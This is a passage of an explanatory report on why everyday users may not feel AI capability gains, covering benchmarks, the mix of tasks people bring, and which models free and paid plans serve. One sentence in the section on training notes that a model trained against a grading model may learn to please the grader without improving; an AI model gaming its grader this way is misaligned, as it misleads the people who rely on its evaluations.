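# Why everyday users may not notice AI progress, and how to measure whether their experience has changed

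## What does it mean to say that users' experience lags behind AI capability?

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and give advice. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026, according to *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a policy report from its developer, OpenAI. Each assistant runs on a model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, and developers replace their models several times a year. Each new model usually scores higher on published tests than the one before. Yet many people who use the assistants daily, for tasks like wording an email or fixing a recipe, say that little has changed, and some say the products have become worse. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) describes a widespread feeling that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

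Everyday users are people who use general assistants, or AI built into other products, for ordinary questions, writing and advice, at home or at work. The claim that their experience lags behind AI capability compares two things that nobody measures in the same way. Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, and testers estimate it with benchmarks. Experience has no standard measure, and writers on the subject mean different things by it.

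### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on equal terms. SWE-bench consists of real problems from popular open-source software, and a model's score is the share it fixes. The best score on the benchmark's verified version rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year before Lovely wrote. Those scores measure performance only on those problems under those test conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports many of its results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it makes its tasks self-contained and well specified to be fair to both humans and machines, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or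 familiarity with a project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the project less. Answering a difficult letter from a sister is an extreme case, because nearly everything that matters is context the model lacks until the person asking for help types it in.

Within those limits, progress has been fast. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached roughly twelve hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al. 2026), reported that public models were improving rapidly at work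 relevant to AI research and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, wondered what percentage of Americans would care.

The same METR update also reports weaker results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what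 Google saw. Naam is criticizing extrapolation from METR's chart rather than METR's measurements. Still, the comparison suggests that a lag between tests and use can appear even among specialists at the companies that build the models.

### What a product adds

Everyday users reach a model through a product, which determines which model runs for each user and request (the served model), how long it may work on the problem, what it carries over from earlier conversations, and whether it can search the web or open a file. *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced* (Jalloh, 2026) lists what changed in the three assistants during the second half of November 2026. Gemini's menu now has separate options for everyday help, deeper analysis and code, which use different models. ChatGPT has a slider for the effort the model spends. Claude offers a monthly recap that appears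 only if the user has switched memory on. None of the companies notified users inside the app, and Jalloh thinks that knowing where to look now separates people who get value from these tools from people who do not.

Changes to a product can also improve or worsen a user's experience while the model stays the same. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, argued early in 2026 that raw intelligence would not be enough to make AI useful. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, she promised a tone each user could adjust, memory, connections to other services, and better speed and reliability. Benchmarks of the underlying model don't measure most of these improvements.

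### What "experience" could mean

In its narrowest sense, users' experience is their success on their own tasks, such as getting a correct answer about a tax form or a letter to the landlord that does its job. Experience can also mean time saved, which depends as much on how long checking and rewriting take as on the quality of the draft. A third sense is satisfaction, or how the exchange felt, which can fall while competence rises. Under Simo's post, one reader was grateful that a later model had moved back towards GPT-4o's emotional warmth, but felt it had not quite got there. Another had asked for notes on a novel and found that the model had turned a war-weary population into one that threw parades.

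The broadest sense is value, meaning what the help was worth in the person's life or work. A user can get many correct, quick and pleasant answers about things that don't matter. Who counts as lagging depends on which sense is used, and OpenAI used two in one month to define the gap, which it calls capability overhang. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the distance between what AI systems can do and the value that people get from them. OpenAI's longer report defines it as the distance between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. Someone who gets everything they need from short, simple questions lags a long way behind under the usage definition, but may not lag at all under the value definition.

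### From a capability gain to a felt gain

Four things have to happen before a user feels that a model has improved. The gain has to fall on tasks the user has, since better theorem-proving doesn't help anyone write a packing list. It has to reach the product they open, which may run an older or smaller model than the one in the headlines. They have to use the product in a way that brings out the gain, since a one-line request for "a cover letter" gives even a strong model little to work with. Finally, they have to notice the difference.

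Improvements can be lost at several stages between the model and the user, and these losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model does better on 30 of every 100 requests a person makes. The product sends half of those 30 to the new model, the person gives enough detail to bring out the difference in half of the requests sent, and they notice the difference in half of those. The person then notices an improvement in fewer than four of every 100 requests, even though everyone involved acted reasonably.

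How much users notice does not rise smoothly with quality. A better answer looks the same to users if the old one was already good enough, but a small gain can feel enormous if the old one fell just short. A passage that the programmer Willison quoted on his website attributes the underuse of AI partly to unreliability, and gives the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Reliability matters even more for longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a twenty-step task without error about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 82% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened to programmers. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes the models of November 2025 as a turning point, and quotes Willison on incremental gains that tip "across an invisible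 capability line". Ordinary requests for a paragraph or a fact have fewer steps that can go wrong, so they offer fewer sudden improvements to notice. People's standards may also rise as AI improves, which would hide real gains from them.

### Five accounts of the gap

Lovely, a freelance journalist, wrote in TIME in January 2025 that AI progress was real but most people couldn't see it. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of "Google-proof" science questions, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had surpassed human experts. Hardly anyone asks an assistant such questions, but anyone could see a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry". In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely admits that as late as June 2024 the improvements since GPT-4 had seemed marginal. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they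 answer, changed Lovely's mind. If this account is right, specialists should report improvement as test scores rise, while laypeople's impressions stay flat and public opinion follows the mistakes people can see.

Dean Valentine, co-founder of ZeroPath, a start-up that uses AI models to find security holes in software, doubted that the gains were reaching even demanding professional work. In spring 2025 Valentine published a post entitled "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (Romero, 2025) discussed it soon afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had markedly improved ZeroPath's results in 2024, but later releases scored higher on public benchmarks with little change in the company's internal tests or its developers' success at finding bugs. Valentine had heard much the same from other founders. The complaint carries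 weight because the team chooses its own model and builds its own software around it, so a weak default model or a lazy prompt is less likely to be the cause. If the complaint holds generally, other teams' private tests made from real work should also stay flat while public benchmark scores rise.

Insiders partly agreed. In the LessWrong discussion under the heading *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a commenter who worked on evaluation at OpenAI endorsed the word "narrow", saying the evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly scoped coding was overwhelming but the public evidence on broad, fuzzy tasks was weaker. A Google DeepMind employee thought benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did. Others suspected ZeroPath's set-up was at fault, since the reasoning models seemed to need different prompting. Valentine conceded that Claude 3.7 had been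 better, just underwhelming. Asked later in the thread whether things had changed since Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a commenter who was apparently Valentine called the experience "completely different" and the vulnerabilities that newer models were finding "crazy". So the complaint applied to a particular period, and the same sort of private test that prompted it later showed a gain.

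In two publications from January 2026, OpenAI argues that people underuse the AI they already have. Besides access, users need what the report calls agency, the ability and incentive to put AI to serious work. OpenAI's main evidence is usage depth, meaning how demanding the tasks are that people give AI. It estimates this by counting the tokens (words or parts of words) a model spends on reasoning, and finds that heavy users of the same paid plan use seven times as many as the typical user. If underuse explains the lag, people with identical access should get very different results, and training or better habits should raise the benefit without a new model. Axios' *The three realities of AI*, from April 2026, cites a finding by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. That fits, though people with harder and better-defined work may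 simply be the ones who stay and become experienced. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the company treats heavy reasoning use as if it were productivity. The second objection is more serious, because a person with easy questions needs few reasoning tokens, and OpenAI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

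In a post on X in April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that many people had formed their view of AI from a free version of ChatGPT they tried the year before. The result, in a phrase Axios quotes, is "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". But paying for the best product would not close that gap by itself, because the recent gains are concentrated in technical work. Karpathy gave two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and, as Newsroom America also notes, it works best where a computer can check success, as in code and mathematics; nobody has an automatic check for good advice. Businesses also pay more for coding than households do for chat, so AI companies put their effort there. If he is right, people will be amazed only when they use a top product for technical work. On the same top plan, a programmer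 should see a dramatic change and someone asking about holidays a modest one.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes the lag to AI's small role in everyday life rather than to the quality of its answers. In September 2026 he called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" after taking a few weeks off for a wedding. Though fluent with the tools, he had found little use for them beyond web searches and a seating chart. Earlier industrial revolutions gave households cheaper clothes, sewing machines and indoor plumbing, but AI has so far put few such goods into homes. When AI does help, people may credit someone else, as when a patient thanks the family doctor for a new drug that AI helped develop. Lambert expects diffusion to take about fifty years, except in knowledge work, where AI is becoming as basic as electricity. We should therefore see change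 in office work well before we see it at home, and surveys about daily life should stay flat for years even if every answer improves.

Several of these accounts can be true together, since they place the loss at different points between the model and the person. But they predict different results if users of a free assistant were given the strongest available model and kept making the same requests. Karpathy's account predicts fewer silly mistakes, but nothing like the improvement programmers see. On OpenAI's account, most of the benefit would come only when people began to ask for different things. Valentine, writing in 2025, would have expected very little improvement from the newest releases. Lambert could accept any of these results, because a better answer to an everyday question, such as what to make for dinner, still makes little difference to the person asking.

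## Do benchmark gains fall on the tasks that people bring?

Benchmark gains fall only partly on the tasks that people bring. Scores have risen fastest in programming, mathematics and similar technical work, which account for only a small share of the messages people send to general assistants. A much better model may therefore bring only a modest improvement to someone with ordinary requests. The size of that improvement depends on the task mix, meaning the share of each kind of request, and on how much room for improvement each kind still has.

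### What people ask

The most detailed public evidence on the task mix comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and Harvard. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and then GPT-5 mini, a small language model, sorted each message into one of 24 categories without any researcher reading it. The team grouped these categories into seven topics. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. In a check on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model's labels correlated highly with human labels.

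Three topics made up about 77% of ChatGPT messages by the end of the period. Practical guidance (29%) covers advice fitted to the person, such as a workout plan or homework help. Seeking information (24%) covers facts that would be the same for anyone. Writing (24%) mostly involves text the user already has, since two-thirds of these requests ask ChatGPT to edit, criticize, translate or summarize something. Technical help, which combines programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5% in a year. Programming alone made up 4.2% of messages over the period.

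These figures describe adults who were logged in to individual plans and had not opted out of sharing their messages for training. They exclude business and school accounts, as well as programmers who reach OpenAI's models through other software. Programming therefore makes up more than 4.2% of AI use overall, but it is rare in the product that most everyday users open.

Newer data show much the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information-seeking still led in the second quarter of 2026, and the fastest-growing use was making and analyzing images and other media, at 7.8% of messages. Claude has always attracted more programmers, but its chat product is also shifting toward everyday use. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving out of the chat product and that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations in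 three months. When Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced in its June report, explanations came first (17%), then documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and technical work made up about a sixth.

People also ask about different things on different devices. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. GeekWire reported that work and technical questions dominated on desktop computers during business hours, while people on phones asked about health throughout the day. These companies count different things, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable, but technical requests are well short of a majority in all of the chat products.

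### Why the gains cluster elsewhere

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it to produce good responses, often through the reinforcement learning that Karpathy pointed to. Chatterji and colleagues explain that the reward can come from another model that has learned to grade responses or from a function with access to the true answer.

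The second source is far more dependable. A developer can give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, let it try thousands of times, and reward the attempts that reach that answer. Code can be run against tests, which it either passes or fails. No person has to read the output, so the process can run at huge scale. A letter of condolence has no such automatic check. A grading model has to stand in for the reader, and the model in training may learn to score well with the grader without learning to write a better letter.

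Test designers face a similar constraint. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps using software tools) to American jobs. The benchmarks held 72,342 tasks and focused mostly on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its work is digital, and law for 0.3%. The team attributes this to convenience, since designers favor areas where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. Their evidence concerns tests rather than training, and jobs rather than home life, so it supports the argument about checkable rewards only indirectly. OpenAI's researchers give a similar reason for the appeal of programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues,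 2026) describes software as a field where AI's output is useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify".

The same mismatch occurs within single subjects. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations. The benchmarks focus on science and looking up facts, while people want broader knowledge they can apply, explained in a structured way. A model could improve a great deal at recalling climate science without becoming much better at helping someone decide whether to replace a boiler.

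Benchmarks also miss some common office tasks. In the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang sorted the 100 most common tasks in a large set of Claude prompts into six capabilities. As of May 2025, they found no benchmark for reviewing someone's work, the second most common capability, or for putting data into a required format. Technical assistance was the most common, at 65.1%. This seems to contradict the ChatGPT figures, but the two are hard to compare because the Sydney data came from Claude, each prompt had been matched to a job task, and one task could involve several capabilities. The study is better evidence of which tests were missing than of what a typical person asks.

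### Room to improve

Even where a benchmark does cover everyday requests, a better model may have little left to add. If the old model already answers 95 of 100 questions of some kind correctly, a perfect successor can gain only five points, a limit known as the ceiling effect. Chatterji and colleagues included "Who was president after Lincoln?" among the sample questions they gave their classifier, and a model from 2023 could answer that as well as any model can now.

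Some everyday requests are harder. For *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 77 requests of the kind people might give a capable human assistant, such as planning a trip or comparing products. One is to find up to three studio apartments to rent. To do well, the model must calculate the monthly and move-in costs correctly, keep them within the limits, and support each rent and availability date with the property's own listing. The best two of 23 combinations of model and agent software, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 42 of the 77 tasks. The pass rate across all runs was 32.3%.

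An answer passes only if it scores at least 85% overall and has no seriously weak part, and many people would happily use one that fails. Still, the strong models lost most of their points on research, often because they made claims that the cited web page didn't fully support, which users won't notice unless they open the link. Models may therefore have little room left to improve on short questions and much more on delegated errands, where users may not notice some of the improvement.

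Huang and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-6 Sol, at different levels of effort. It passed 23 tasks at the lowest setting and 35 at the highest. Extended reasoning, which developers train heavily on checkable problems in mathematics and code, evidently helps with everyday tasks too, at least when the request is long enough for reasoning to matter.

### How the task mix changes the size of a gain

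A simple formula puts these pieces together. Divide requests into types, and suppose for the moment that the mix stays the same when a new model arrives. Then:

change in average success = the sum, over all types, of (share of that type × change in success on it)

In an invented example, a new model raises success by 2 points on easy requests, 10 on medium ones and 30 on technical ones. Success on the easy requests was already near its ceiling.

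| Type of request | Success before | Success after | Change (points) | Share of everyday requests | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 2 | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 70% | 80% | 10 | 15% | 30% |
| Technical | 40% | 70% | 30 | 5% | 60% |

For the everyday mix, the gain is 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.6 points. For the benchmark, it is 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.60 × 30 = 21.2 points. The model improves by the same amount on each type of request in both sums, so the benchmark gain is more than four times as large only because the weights differ.

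The 4.6-point gain is also uneven. Technical requests make up a twentieth of the mix but account for a third of the gain, so someone who never makes them gains only about 3.3 points. A programmer whose mix is closer to the benchmark's would see a gain closer to the headline figure, as Karpathy's account of the gap predicts.

The numbers in this calculation are invented, though the 5% technical share is close to what Chatterji and colleagues measured. Nobody has measured how the remaining requests divide into easy and medium, and if EverydayBench is a guide, more of them may be hard than it appears. With 50% easy and 45% medium, the everyday gain rises to 7 points, still only a third of the benchmark gain. Real success rates for each type are also missing. Chatterji and colleagues have a classifier that estimates users' satisfaction from the conversation, but it doesn't measure whether the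 answer worked. The formula also gives every message equal weight, so a question about a drug interaction counts the same as a request for a synonym.

### Other reasons why scores travel badly

The formula treats a point on a benchmark as a point of success, but a benchmark score usually has no natural unit, because it depends on which tasks the designer chose to include. If 20 of a test's 100 problems can be solved with the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 20 points, while a broad improvement across many skills might add only five. Scores can still rank two models roughly, or show that a model can now do something it couldn't do before. But the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much more useful the model has become. METR's time horizons are better in this respect because they are measured in hours of skilled human work, which mean something outside the test. Those are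 mostly hours of software work, though, and there is no standard way to compare them with improvements in, say, advice about a difficult neighbor.

Some scores are also inflated because test questions and answers end up in the internet text used to train new models, so a model may recall an answer it should have worked out. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) lists this contamination among the possible reasons why models do well on tests but disappoint in industry. It cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's performance dropped quickly on questions that were poorly represented in training data. Contamination especially distorts comparisons over time, since an old test has had longer to spread online before a newer model is trained. But it can't explain the whole rise in scores, because Valentine's private security tests, which developers could hardly have trained on, eventually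 showed large gains too.

Benchmark prompts also tend to be clearer and more complete than what people write. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) examines eight benchmarks on personal health data. Some of the test questions used "std", short for standard deviation, where a real person would ask about fluctuation. The tests also tended to assume that people's records were clean, complete and consistent over time, which isn't the case when someone changes fitness trackers halfway through a year.

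In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much worse models do when users' requests are untidy. Their test, RUT-Bench, published in June 2026, contains 234 tasks in simulated services, such as booking a room, each written seven ways. One version comes from an ideal user, while in the others the user leaves out essential details, buries the request in irrelevant information, mentions things that don't exist, changes the subject, sets contradictory conditions, or is rude. To succeed, a model must take the necessary steps in a permitted order and leave the service in the right state.

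The best of the 19 models, GPT-5.4, scored 37.3% overall, though newer models have since replaced it. Scores fell by far the most when the user left out details. The five strongest commercial models averaged 42.9% with the ideal user and 23.5% when details were missing. Rudeness lowered their scores by less than five points.

Six of the seven versions in RUT-Bench are untidy by design, so its low overall score is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues had a model label 1,000 real English conversations from WildChat, and only 22.6% fell into an untidy category. At that share, untidiness would lower the commercial models' scores by about two points if all six kinds were equally common, and by a little over four if every untidy user left out details. Both losses are much smaller than the gap between 43% and 100%, so most of the failures on RUT-Bench come from the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

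Missing details have a larger effect on the gains from a better model. With the ideal user, the commercial models beat a group of small, cheap models by about 26 points. When details are missing, the lead shrinks to about 16 points, a drop of more than a third. These models were all available at the same time, but the gap between an old model and its successor probably shrinks in a similar way.

These figures need some caution because a language model wrote the untidy messages, and real people's messages are untidy in stranger ways. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a different test. Changing the model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to nine points. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated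 it on moderately difficult ones.

### Does the task mix change as models improve?

The analysis so far assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed, but people may bring harder work to models as the models improve. Someone who once asked for a synonym might now ask for a whole report, and so start to benefit from the gains on difficult tasks.

People do broaden what they ask. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that, within six months, people who signed up from October 2025 onward had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Better models may not have caused this, since people also find new uses for a model that stays the same. Meanwhile, the technical share of ChatGPT use fell over a year in which models became much better at technical work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that this is probably because Codex, the company's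 agent for programming and other work, is drawing such requests away. Testing the objection therefore requires looking at Codex itself.

Johnston and colleagues did so, and their findings at first seem to support the objection. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and growth was fastest among people who were not developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developer users has increased 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organizations since August 2025. They use Codex to draft documents, analyze spreadsheets and coordinate communication, among other things. Requests also became more ambitious. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did.

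Several details weaken this. A model estimated the hours, and one big request in a month is enough to count, so people are more likely to qualify simply by using Codex more often. "Non-developer" describes what a person mostly asks Codex for, so an engineer who uses it mainly for memos would count as one. Over the same months OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts, so better models were not the only cause of the growth. Most importantly, the growth started from almost nothing. In June 2026 fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organizations. The objection holds for a growing minority, most of them at work, but the old mix is still a fair approximation for people on personal accounts.

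A changing mix can also mean that a larger share of a person's requests fail after an upgrade. In the invented example, average success on everyday requests was 88.5% with the old model and would be 93.1% with the new one if the mix stayed the same. But suppose the person is impressed and starts handing over much more technical work, so that their mix becomes 60% easy, 15% medium and 25% technical. Their average success is now 87.7%, slightly lower than before the upgrade, even though the model has improved on every type of request and the person gets work done that they would never have attempted.

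## Which AI do everyday users actually get?

Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini get a smaller model than the one that makes the news, and it answers quickly, with little reasoning, unless they ask for more. Several settings determine this, and users see only some of them.

When someone pastes a rental contract into ChatGPT and asks what it would cost to leave early, their plan determines which models they can use. The product uses a default model unless they pick another, and an effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Some products also have a router, software that chooses between a quick model and a slower one based on the request. If the user has reached a usage limit, the product either stops answering or switches to a smaller model.

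In early December 2026, ChatGPT could handle the question about the contract in at least four ways, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The free plan sent it to GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Selecting "Think" gave Luna more time but didn't switch to a stronger model. Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Sol or, as it rolled out, GPT-6.2, and could raise the effort as far as High. The Pro plan added a higher effort level and GPT-6 Pro, which ran on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Pro had a weekly limit, and when users on the $200 version of the plan reached it, ChatGPT switched automatically to the older GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

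Gemini has a similar ladder. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* sets out the arrangement that began to take effect on October 9:

| Plan | ChatGPT, December 2026 | Gemini, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | Flash-Lite |
| Cheapest subscription | Go: GPT-5.6 Luna | AI Plus: Flash-Lite and Flash |
| Middle subscription | Plus: GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2, up to High effort | AI Pro: adds the Pro model and Deep Think |
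| Top subscription | Pro: adds Extra High effort and GPT-6 Pro | AI Ultra: same models as AI Pro, 5 or 20 times its limits |

Gemini's free users cannot choose their model, but they can raise the effort from low to medium or high, which uses up their allowance faster. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reports that the menu offers them a single option called "Auto", which does not identify the model. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, identified it at the time of the announcement as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although Google had already released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models, so the names in the table may soon be out of date.

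Few people are on the higher tiers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribed. That figure is more than a year old and leaves out people who get a business account from an employer. It also overstates how many individuals have access to a stronger chat model today, because Go subscribers pay but still get Luna.

### From less of the best model to a different model

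When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free and paying users still got the same main model. Subscribers mostly paid for more usage, and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the difference as "usage volume". Free users who reached their limit moved to GPT-5 mini until the limit reset.

That arrangement still held in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed the new model as available on every plan, though free users had a limited allowance in each five-hour window. Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before being switched to a mini version. In August OpenAI made Luna the default for Free and Go users, and soon afterwards removed the cap on their text chats. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* presented this as an expansion of access. Limits remain on file uploads, images and other tools.

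Google made a similar change. In April 2026 it gave free users "basic access" to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most advanced model in the app at the time, and let them continue with a faster model when their allowance ran out. Since October, free users have had no access to the Pro model.

Whether this left someone worse off depends on how much they used the assistant. Someone who asked three or four questions a day would rarely have reached the old limit, so nearly all their questions went to the best general model. They now always get a smaller one. A heavy user may have spent much of the day on the mini version and could well be better off with unlimited Luna. Big launches also used to change what light users got that same day, but GPT-6 changed nothing in the free chat.

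Plans also differ in how much text the model can take into account at once. In April Google allowed free users 32,000 tokens, AI Plus subscribers 128,000, and subscribers to the two higher plans a million, which it equated with about 1,500 pages. At that rate, 32,000 tokens is about 48 pages. When a free user's ChatGPT conversation grows too long, ChatGPT may offer to start a new chat from a summary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. The new chat can then seem to ignore what the user said earlier.

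### What happened when software chose for people

The launch of GPT-5 is the clearest evidence of how much defaults matter. Before it, ChatGPT subscribers chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, and had to know that o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not. GPT-5 replaced these with a single option. A router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred.

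A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The increase was far too quick for people to have learned a new skill. Before August, 93% of Plus subscribers used no reasoning model on a typical day, though their subscription included several.

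This was not a clean experiment, because the models, the limits and the menu all changed at once, and a famous launch brings people in to try things. Altman's percentages also count people, not messages, so someone whose question went to the reasoning model once counts the same as someone who used it all day. The 93% of free users who still didn't use it may not have needed it, for example if they were only asking for synonyms. Even so, the figures are evidence against a simple version of OpenAI's later argument that people underuse AI because they lack the ability or incentive to do more, since many people used more of it as soon as they no longer had to choose a model.

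OpenAI later gave the choice back to free users. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Free and Go users reached the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 mini through a "Thinking" option in a menu. The Think button that arrived in August is easier to find, but users still have to recognize a hard question and remember to press it. If the pattern from before GPT-5 holds, most won't. Extra effort also helped GPT-6 Sol with the everyday tasks in EverydayBench, so this matters for ordinary requests as well as for mathematics.

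Only business workspaces still have automatic thinking, a setting that lets ChatGPT reason longer when a user has chosen the instant mode. Plus and Pro subscribers don't have it on the web and must set the thinking level themselves.

### Voice, search and software at work

Many people also use AI through channels where they don't think about models at all. Voice was the weakest of these for a long time. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text chat. When he asked it for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, it answered April 2024. He concluded that it came from the era of GPT-4o, a model two years old by then. Models don't always report their cutoffs correctly, but Karpathy made the same complaint that week and suspected that OpenAI had half abandoned the feature. He was reacting to popular videos in which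 the voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions". Viewers could reasonably take these videos as a guide to the state of AI because, as Willison noted, people expect an AI that talks to be the smartest one.

OpenAI has since replaced that model with GPT-Live, which has a knowledge cutoff of July 31, 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. Its voice model can listen and speak at the same time, and can pass questions that need reasoning or a web search to a text model. The quality of a spoken answer therefore depends partly on whether the voice model passes the question on, and partly on which text model receives it. At launch, the text model was GPT-5.5. Since September, it can be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

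The voice model also varies with the plan. As of the end of October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, Plus and Pro subscribers talk to GPT-Live-1.1, while Free and Go users talk to a version called Quip. The older voice mode remains in the settings, and subscribers still need it to show ChatGPT live video or share their screen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* reports that more than 150 million people a week use features like Voice and Dictation, although Dictation only turns speech into text and doesn't change which model answers.

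Search engines reach even more people. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in August 2026 came across AI summaries in their search results at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Eddy cautions that summaries may have become more common, people may notice them more, or both. Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw them, so some respondents have probably read AI summaries without realizing it.

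Someone who searches for a medicine's side effects and reads the AI summary at the top has used AI without choosing a model, an effort level or even an assistant. People don't necessarily rely on the summaries they see, and the accuracy of those summaries is a separate question, but a wrong one may shape someone's opinion of AI more than any launch does. Payment also affects which model people can use in search. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google's AI Pro and Ultra subscribers can use Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship model, in the search engine's AI Mode.

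People who use ChatGPT at work may not choose their own model, because administrators of Business and Enterprise workspaces can control which models their colleagues may use. When GPT-5.4 mini came out in March, OpenAI let Enterprise customers keep it as the default for automatic routing. If an employee finds the company's assistant no better than last year's, the administrator's settings may be the reason.

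The same account can also get different models in different parts of one product. Free users get Luna in the chat but the larger GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, which is for longer tasks, but not in the ordinary chat window. Johnston and colleagues found that few people on personal accounts use Codex. OpenAI therefore offers its strongest models mostly in places everyday users seldom visit, which fits Karpathy's argument about where AI companies put their effort.

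### Models that only a few can use

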